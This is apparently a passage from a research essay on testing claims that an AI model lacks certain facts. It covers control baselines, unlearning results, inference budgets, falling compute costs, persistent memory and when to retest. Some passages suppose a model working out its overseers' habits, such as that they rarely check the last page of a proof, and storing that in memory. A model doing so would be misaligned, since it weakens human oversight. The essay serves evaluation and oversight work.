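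Subtraction cannot detect knowledge when a model has enough attempts to try every plausible answer. If the answer is a month and the model gets twelve guesses, a model that knows the answer and a model that doesn't both score 100%. The difference is zero, so the indexed claim of absence is true of both. The number of attempts therefore has to stay well below the number of plausible answers, or the model has to commit to one final answer.

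Requiring a final answer also tests whether the model can recognise the right candidate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the *generation-verification gap* as pass@k minus the success rate after some method has picked one of the k answers. A perfect checker makes the gap zero. If a model doesn't know the overseer's month of birth, lists all twelve months and guesses one, the gap is 92 percentage points. Evaluators should use the score after picking if they are concerned about what the model itself can act on, and pass@k if they are concerned about a user who can check answers, for example on a login page.

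### Comparing with a model that never saw the facts

For many questions nobody can list all the possible answers, so the evaluator cannot calculate the guessing rate. A *control model*, trained the same way but without the facts being tested, can provide it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, had such a control when they tested whether unlearned facts come back after repeated sampling. One of their tests used invented authors. They took a small model that had learned facts about these authors, applied several unlearning methods, and drew 200 answers to each question. If c of n answers are right, the chance that a random selection of k includes a right one is

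1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Just two right answers among 200 give a selection of 100 a 75% chance of including one. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows some of the resulting scores.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
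| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Control, never trained on the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods create only an illusion of forgetting, because correct answers reappear as the number of samples grows. But the score of the control, which had no such facts to forget, also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622. It may guess well because the questions contain hints. In a test on news articles, one question was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The control produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples, and a number close to the old one is an obvious guess.

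The baseline must use the same number of samples as the model. At 128 answers, the model unlearned with NPO scores 0.123 above the control. Comparing its 128 answers with the control's single answer would give a difference of 0.576, but most of that difference would come from the unequal number of samples, not from remaining knowledge. The model unlearned with BLUR-NPO scores below the control at both settings, so this test gives no evidence that it retains more than a model that never saw the facts.

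RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and trains it against any right answers it gives. The resulting model scores only 0.041 on the targeted questions with 128 answers, far less than a model that lacked the knowledge would, while still doing well on other questions. Its answers to the targeted questions may simply vary less. But if it specifically avoids the right answers, its behaviour still depends on them, and someone could learn about the missing fact by noticing which plausible answer never appears. Evaluators should therefore investigate scores far below the baseline as well as scores above it.

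A domain-restricted model has no obvious control to compare it with, because it was itself never trained on the subject. An easy alternative is to shuffle the answer key. The evaluator groups questions with the same kind of answer, such as months or cities, then scores the model's answers against the correct answers to other questions in the group. This shows how often the model's guessing habits alone produce a match. Unlike a control model, a shuffled key does not correct for hints in the question. If the model infers that someone with a French name lives in France, it will beat the shuffled key, as it should when the claim being tested is that the model cannot work out facts about people.

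### When a search engine is in the toolset

One might object that claims that name a budget and toolset are uninformative about the model once the toolset includes open web search, since any competent model with a search engine then counts as knowing nearly everything.

An evaluator can check whether a model's answers come from its search engine by giving the same search engine to a control model that never saw the subject. If both models answer 90% of the questions, the search engine accounts for the result. If the control answers only 60%, the first model's own knowledge is helping it to search or to understand what it finds.

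Aaronson uses a comparison of this kind against the argument that a waterfall could be said to play chess. If we label the water's states suitably, we can describe its flow as computing good moves. But anyone using the waterfall would need a program to turn chess positions into states of the water and read the moves back out. Aaronson conjectures that a program could play equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess. An evaluator can likewise test whether the stored knowledge or the search tool contributes to an answer by removing one and keeping everything else the same.

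Under this reply, a safety claim can be true and still seriously mislead readers. If a filtered model and its control both answer 90% of questions about the overseers, a developer can truthfully report that the filtered model is "no better than baseline", even though it can find out most things about them. The baseline therefore has to fit the purpose of the claim. Comparing the model with a control that has the same tools measures what the model's stored knowledge adds, but testing whether the whole system lacks a fact requires comparing it with guessing.

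If absence means that a model does no better than guessing, very few claims of absence hold once the model can use an open search engine. This reflects what such systems can do and is not a flaw in the definition.

### Claims about the weights alone

A developer may want to claim only that the weights do not contain a fact, whatever the model can do with tools. It seems odd to attach a token budget to that claim, since the weights stay the same however many tokens the model writes.

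Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to separate the cases that need an index from those that do not. They define how much an observer with limited abilities can learn about one thing, Y, from another, X. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the average error, in bits, of the observer's best prediction of Y without seeing X. The second is the average error of the best prediction after seeing X. Suppose Y is a month of birth and all months are equally likely. Without X, the best method gives each month a probability of 1/12, for an error of 3.6 bits. If the observer can use X to give the correct month a probability of 1/2 every time, the error falls to 1 bit, and X contains 2.6 bits of usable information. The formula therefore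 excludes what the observer could guess without X, and V represents the budget and toolset.

Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon's mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message creates usable information for a program that can only analyse ordinary language. A claim that an encrypted message is useless to an observer is therefore incomplete without a description of what the observer can compute.

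If X and Y are statistically independent, however, usable information is zero for every V. For example, a customer number that a bank drew at random after training ended is independent of the model's weights. The claim that the weights contain no information about the number is true for every budget, so it doesn't have to name a budget or a toolset. The claim that the model can't produce the number does have to name a toolset, because the model might be able to open the bank's files, but it still doesn't have to name a budget.

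A large body of human writing contains some evidence about most facts about people. A developer can claim that the weights do not store a particular fact without naming a budget or toolset, but that claim may reassure nobody, because the model may be able to work the fact out. The claim is also hard to test, since a better probe might find what the first one missed. The developer would do better to cite records of what went into the training data, which do not depend on any inference budget.

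### Which budget matters

An unlimited budget is a poor standard for judging a claim that a model lacks a fact. If the claim failed whenever some computation, however long, could produce the answer, no model could lack a fact implied by what it already knows. Aaronson gives the example of the next prime after 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which was the largest known prime in 2011. One can write a program that is certain to find the next prime, but nobody would say that it was known. He suggests that the difference between the two primes lies in having an efficient method for producing them.

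Efficiency in this sense describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it does not set a budget for a single question. Aaronson notes that perfect chess on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps. This number is technically a constant because the size of the board is fixed, but no computer could ever carry out that many steps. Somebody still has to choose a budget for a particular model and question.

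A developer might reasonably choose the budget that users get in one session, but users can exceed it by opening more sessions. If each session stops after 100,000 tokens, a user can spend 10 million by opening a hundred. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest when this would work. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs that shared a budget did better than one long run once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the long run remained better until the total reached about 9 million. A per-session limit may therefore offer some protection against long derivations but little against facts that the model reaches through many short attempts. A user could also weaken the protection by copying the model's notes from one session into the next.

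The limit disappears if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Budgets also tend to grow, so a claim tied to today's ordinary use may soon be out of date. An evaluator can allow for this growth by testing at the deployment budget and at one ten or a hundred times larger.

Another objection is that a fact the model can reach only with a large budget is less dangerous than one it already knows. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 56 hours to write 10 million. If it has to work out an overseer's habits this way during a conversation, it will finish too late to use them in that conversation. The derivation also leaves a long reasoning trace, and perhaps tool calls, for overseers to inspect, while immediate recall leaves much less.

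This is a good reason to report how much computation a model needs to reach a fact, not only whether it can. It is a weaker reason to ignore facts that need a lot of computation. A reasoning trace need not show what the computation accomplished, as the experiments with meaningless filler demonstrated. A model with a memory file also has to derive the fact only once, because it can save the conclusion and every later run can read it in a few tokens. The description of the toolset should therefore include whether memory persists between runs.

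### A specimen claim

The following claim is hypothetical. The model does not exist, and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | Hypothetical value |
|---|---|
| Model (M) | Version 1.2 of a mathematics model with 30 billion weights |
| Toolset (T) | Python without network access, on a system without a clock or personal names; no memory between runs; no feedback on answers |
| Budget (b) | Up to 10 million tokens per run, five runs per question, one final answer per run |
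| Tokens used | Median of 3 million; 12% of runs reached the limit |
| Questions (Q) | 1,000 open questions about human bodies and daily habits |
| Baseline (s₀) | The same answers scored against a shuffled key: 1.9% correct |
| Model's score (s) | 2.1% correct, averaged over the five runs |
| Margin (δ) | 1.5 percentage points, chosen before the test |
| Check on the questions | An ordinary model of the same size, with the same tools and budget, got 68% correct |

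The developer would then write: "With offline Python and up to 10 million tokens per run, version 1.2's accuracy on these 1,000 questions is at most 1.5 percentage points higher than its own guessing habits would produce."

The measured difference is 0.2 points. With 1,000 questions and a score near 2%, chance could shift it by about 0.9 points either way at 95% confidence, ignoring the small error in the baseline. The true difference could be as high as 1.1 points, which is still inside the margin. The model could therefore know the answers to about 11 of the 1,000 questions, so a developer worried about one particular fact would have to test it separately.

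## How quickly a claim of absence expires

A claim of absence *expires* when it was true with one token budget and set of tools but is false with those now in use. The hypothetical mathematics model did no better than guessing on questions about people when it had offline Python and 10 million tokens per run. Suppose that two years later its users give the same model a billion tokens and a search engine. The developer's published claim is still true because it states the test conditions, but it no longer describes the model as people use it.

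How quickly a claim of absence expires depends on what kept the model from the fact. If it was the cost of computation, the claim usually expires gradually, as computing gets cheaper and people spend more on it. For example, between 2020 and 2026 the factoring record rose from a 250-digit RSA number to a 260-digit one. A better algorithm could suddenly speed this up.

A claim of absence that depends on a missing tool can become false the day somebody connects the tool. The filtered biology models nearly caught up with the unfiltered one once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. This can happen without the developer's involvement. A user who has downloaded the weights can add a search engine, and a model that already has one gains access to a fact when somebody puts it on a web page.

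When a model has no information about a fact, such as a bank's random customer number, a closed-book claim of absence expires only if information about that fact reaches the model. Cheaper computing and higher spending don't affect the claim.

Some claims of absence depend on more than one obstacle. A mathematics model without search may be unable to learn who checks its proofs. Once it has search, working out the names from scattered pages may still take millions of tokens, so the claim that it can't identify the checkers holds for a while, then becomes less reliable as computation gets cheaper.

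### A formula for the gradual case

Suppose an evaluator tests a model at a budget b, measured in money, and the model fails. It would have succeeded at a larger budget, B. Each year the cost of the needed work falls by a factor r, and the amount people spend on such a question grows by a factor s. After t years the work costs B/rᵗ and people spend b × sᵗ. The claim expires when the two are equal:

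B / rᵗ = b × sᵗ

This gives (r × s)ᵗ = B/b, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(B/b) / ln(r × s)

If the work costs 100 times the tested budget and spending stays constant (s = 1), the claim lasts about 2.9 years at r = 5, 2.0 years at r = 10 and 1.2 years at r = 50. This duration is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of cost to tested budget, so at r = 10 a ratio ten times larger adds only one year.

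Blind search is the exception, because the work it requires doubles with every unknown bit. If a search needs 2¹⁰⁰ times the work allowed in the test (a gap of 100 bits), the claim of absence lasts about 30 years even if the feasible amount of work grows tenfold every year.

However, the evaluator doesn't know B. A failed test is evidence that B is larger than b, but B could be twice b or 2¹⁰⁰ times b, and for some questions no budget is enough. The formula can therefore produce scenarios, but it can't predict when a particular claim will expire.

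A developer can still use it to choose a safety margin. If ordinary users spend d per question and the evaluator tested at a larger budget b, the claim should hold in ordinary use for roughly ln(b/d) / ln(r × s) years, provided the assumed rates are right and neither the model nor its tools change. Suppose users of the mathematics model normally use 100,000 tokens per question. A test at 10 million tokens leaves a hundredfold margin, which lasts two years at r × s = 10. But the median run in that test stopped after 3 million tokens, so it is safer to assume a thirtyfold margin, which lasts about a year and a half.

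### How fast the cost of a fixed result falls

Published estimates of r run from below 2 to 900, largely because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, identified the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score at each date, then fitted a trend to the price per token. In March 2023, matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat that score for $0.12. Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median was 200 when only data from January 2024 onwards were included. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would last.

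A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because newer models can use more tokens to reach it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. For a set of software tasks, the estimated factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

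Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's: they count tokens, they leave out the early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have many more models per benchmark. Counting tokens probably matters most for reasoning models, which Epoch AI had excluded. For the models it did include, Epoch AI found that the cost of a whole evaluation had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold fall per year.

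The rate also depends on how hard the task is. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. At those rates, a hundredfold gap closes in 1.3 years in the highest group and 8.7 years in the lowest.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast prices fell across the whole market. Zhu inferred each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then used a regression to compare prices at equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (r = 1.7, 95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores give central estimates of r between 1.4 and 2.4. The whole fall came in 2025, in steps as new models went on sale, with none found from January to July 2026.

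Zhu's result differs from the earlier studies partly because it averages over every model on sale, while a cost-conscious user would pick only the cheapest adequate one. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability, and that price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. For models above the 75th percentile, the factor was 2.3. Zhu's thresholds differ from Epoch AI's, so these results don't prove a slowdown, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2023 and 2024 rates still hold.

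The price per completed task is the best match for r in the formula, because an absence claim concerns a fixed piece of work. Zhu's data do not establish any quality-adjusted decline in this price, but the test is weak. Zhu took the number of tokens each model needs from a single measurement in July or August 2026 and applied it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in a dataset by Emberson and Roodman. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, which Zhu's data cannot confirm or refute.

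The table gives the time to close a hundredfold gap at each rate if spending stays constant.

| What the estimate follows | r | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest price per token at a fixed score, to early 2025 (Epoch AI, median) | 50 | 1.2 |
| Cost of completing tasks, since 2023 (Emberson and Roodman, reported by Zhu) | 13 | 1.8 |
| Cheapest price of running a benchmark at a fixed score, 2024–2025 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 2.9 to 2.0 |
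| Price per token at constant capability, 2025–2026 (Zhu) | 1.7 | 9 |
| Price per token of unchanged models, 2025–2026 (Zhu) | 1.07 | 66 |

For someone who can switch to the cheapest adequate model, an r of 5 to 10 is probably the most useful range, because Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens and follow the models such a person would choose. Given the 2026 prices, it may also be worth trying an r near 2, at which a hundredfold gap lasts 6.6 years.

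### Growth in spending

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the record-setting models are larger and reason for longer. A hundredfold gap closes in 1.7 years if r = 5 and s = 3, and in under eleven months if r = 10 and s = 18.

These values of s are probably too high for most purposes, because they reflect the cost of setting a record, which most users don't need to do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that the cost of using AI can rise for two reasons. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may use more computation relative to what a person would cost. Only higher spending on the same question makes a claim about that question expire sooner. This problem affects the benchmark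 figures less than total spending on AI, because a benchmark's questions stay the same. Still, growth of 18 times a year would raise the cost of a one-dollar question to $5,800 after three years, so it is unlikely to last.

A user who normally pays a dollar per question can also pay a hundred dollars today for one that matters, and a hundredfold gap in cost gives no protection in that case. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects the threat to appear first when someone scales up inference, perhaps 100,000-fold, for a few important tasks. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

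A developer should set s according to who might want the fact. For ordinary use, a steady growth rate is reasonable. If a determined person might seek one particular fact, the evaluator should estimate the most that person would spend and test at that budget from the start.

### Frozen models and their successors

Most of the price falls in these studies come from new models replacing old ones, so they are weak evidence of how the price of a single model with unchanged weights moves. Zhu found that the price per token of unchanged models fell by only about 7% a year. One exception is GPT-3, whose price dropped from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022, according to Epoch AI's data. But Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing a proprietary model's price after release.

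List prices may not track the cost of running a model, though, because its owner may serve it more cheaply each year and keep the savings. Anyone who holds the weights can also run them on newer hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, which gives an r of about 1.4. With hardware gains alone, a hundredfold gap takes 13 years to close, and the 100-bit search takes about 190 years. After allowing for hardware and competition, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses their figure of 3.22, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Much of that gain comes with new models, through better training data or designs that use only part of the network for each token. Faster serving software is most likely to help an old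 model.

A claim of absence about a frozen model is more likely to expire because people spend more on running the model than because its tokens get cheaper. If spending triples each year and hardware costs fall by 30% a year, the gap closes in about 3.2 years, compared with 13 years if spending stays flat.

A claim of absence can also expire at once if someone finds a better way to use the model. This may be a better *scaffold*, the software that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its context, or just a better prompt. For example, a list of nine kings let Gemini 2.5 Flash name the tenth king of Nepal at almost no cost.

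A developer needs to make a new claim of absence for each successor model, even if it filtered the training data in the same way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance at a given inference budget has risen over time and that the largest useful token budget has grown. The gain per token shows no consistent trend.

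Tests by McFadyen and colleagues suggest why an old claim of absence cannot be updated just by shortening its expiry. They counted a task as within a model's reach if it solved the task in at least two separate runs. Later models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The main improvement was that they solved problems earlier models had not solved within the tested budget. A yearly rate of price decline does not describe this change, because a newer model may need only an ordinary budget B for a problem that the older model could solve only with an enormous budget, or perhaps not at any budget.

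A successor to a domain-restricted model might infer things about people from the same mathematical text from which its predecessor inferred nothing about them. New training data may also contain leaks that the old data did not. Records of the old data and scores from the old model cannot rule out either possibility.

### Memory that persists between runs

Suppose a model with a memory file uses 10 million tokens to work out that its overseers rarely check the last page of a long proof, then saves the conclusion in a 50-token note. If 10,000 later runs read the note, the derivation averages 1,000 tokens per run, and reading the note adds 50. A limit of 100,000 tokens per run would not stop those later runs from using the conclusion.

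The model can also spread the derivation itself over many runs by saving its progress. At 1,000 runs a day and 100,000 tokens per run, it processes 100 million tokens a day. If 1% of them go to one question, and the notes preserve the useful work, the model will have used 10 million tokens on that question after ten days, even if prices and the budget per run stay the same. The relevant budget for a model with memory is therefore the total across all runs that share the memory, and it grows for as long as the model stays in use.

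A model may save a wrong conclusion in its memory file, and later runs may rely on it without repeating the derivation that would have exposed the mistake. The developer can read the file, search it for facts about people and delete it. Deleting it restores the conditions that existed before the model saved anything, unless a copy remains elsewhere, including with a user.

Training a model on its own outputs can have a similar effect that is much harder to undo. Ord describes *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce, without the extra computation, what another model achieved with it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go. The system used a search through possible moves to improve on its network's first choices, then trained the network to make the better choices directly. After many rounds, the network could play at a professional level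 without any search, at a rating of 3,055. (With search it reached 5,185.)

Training a mathematics model on its own reasoning traces may store facts about people in its weights that it previously had to infer. Ord doubts that many rounds of this process will work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that nobody had shown that it does. But storing a fact that already appears in the traces would not take many rounds. The developer should therefore filter the traces as carefully as any other training data and test the newly trained model as a successor.

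### Projecting results to larger budgets

Testing at a hundred times the ordinary budget is expensive, so evaluators may want to test at several smaller budgets and extrapolate from the results. McFadyen and colleagues cite Tommaso Cerruti's May 2026 article, *Safety evals should project test-time compute*, in support of reporting results over a range of budgets, especially when the question is what a well-funded user could achieve.

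In cybersecurity tests, AISI, the institute where McFadyen and colleagues work, found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. AISI warned that larger samples could change its curves and plateaus. The trend must also end eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

For absence claims, the more serious problem is at the bottom of the curve. Suppose a program tries the possible values of a secret number one by one and can recognise the right one. With a budget that covers 0.1% of the values, it finds the number 0.1% of the time, and with ten times that budget, 1% of the time. An evaluator who assumes that every further tenfold increase adds the same 0.9 points will predict a success rate of 2.8% at a budget that covers all the values, when the true rate is 100%.

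A long derivation can mislead in the same way. If a model needs twenty steps and the tested budget allows twelve, the score may stay at the guessing rate until the budget is large enough and then rise quickly. The later rise can't be predicted from the flat part of the curve. A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On a simulated network attack with 32 milestones, McFadyen and colleagues found that performance levelled off for both the oldest and the newest of five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the milestones.

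Projection is more trustworthy when the model already answers a fair share of the questions, the curve rises steadily over several tenfold increases in budget, and the projection goes only a little beyond the tested range. An evaluator can check it by fitting the curve without the largest tested budget and seeing whether it predicts that result. Projection is useful for estimating how fast a known leak will grow, but it is weak evidence that a model still scoring at the guessing rate will stay there at an untested budget. It also can't account for a new tool, because the data contain no runs with it.

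### When to test again

Many AI safety rules use the amount of training computation to determine which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ord argues that inference weakens such thresholds. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times as much inference computation and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Four tenfold increases in inference would then substitute for three in training, which is close to MIRI's ratio of 1.4 to 1.

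Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon the thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from extra inference, and current methods often reach a point where more computation doesn't help. But he thinks testing a model without reasoning is not enough if people could run it with a large inference budget. He notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's requirements for the most advanced models, requires developers to account for inference computation. He also suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget.

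Some company frameworks have set intervals for repeating tests. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic was to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out the model's abilities. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

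Intervals like these suit a capability that grows with training. They would catch most successor models, and a six-month rule would also catch some improvements in prompts and scaffolds. They are too long for a claim that depends on the model lacking a tool, because a developer can make that claim false in an afternoon by switching on web search.

An absence claim should therefore list the events that would end it and give a date for the next test. For the hypothetical mathematics model, those events would include any change to the weights, a network connection, memory between runs, and a budget above the one in the test. At r × s = 10, the model's thirtyfold margin lasts about eighteen months, so a cautious developer might repeat the test after nine, using the best scaffold then available. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can prevent these events, so the original test should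 match the tools and spending of the most determined user the developer is worried about.
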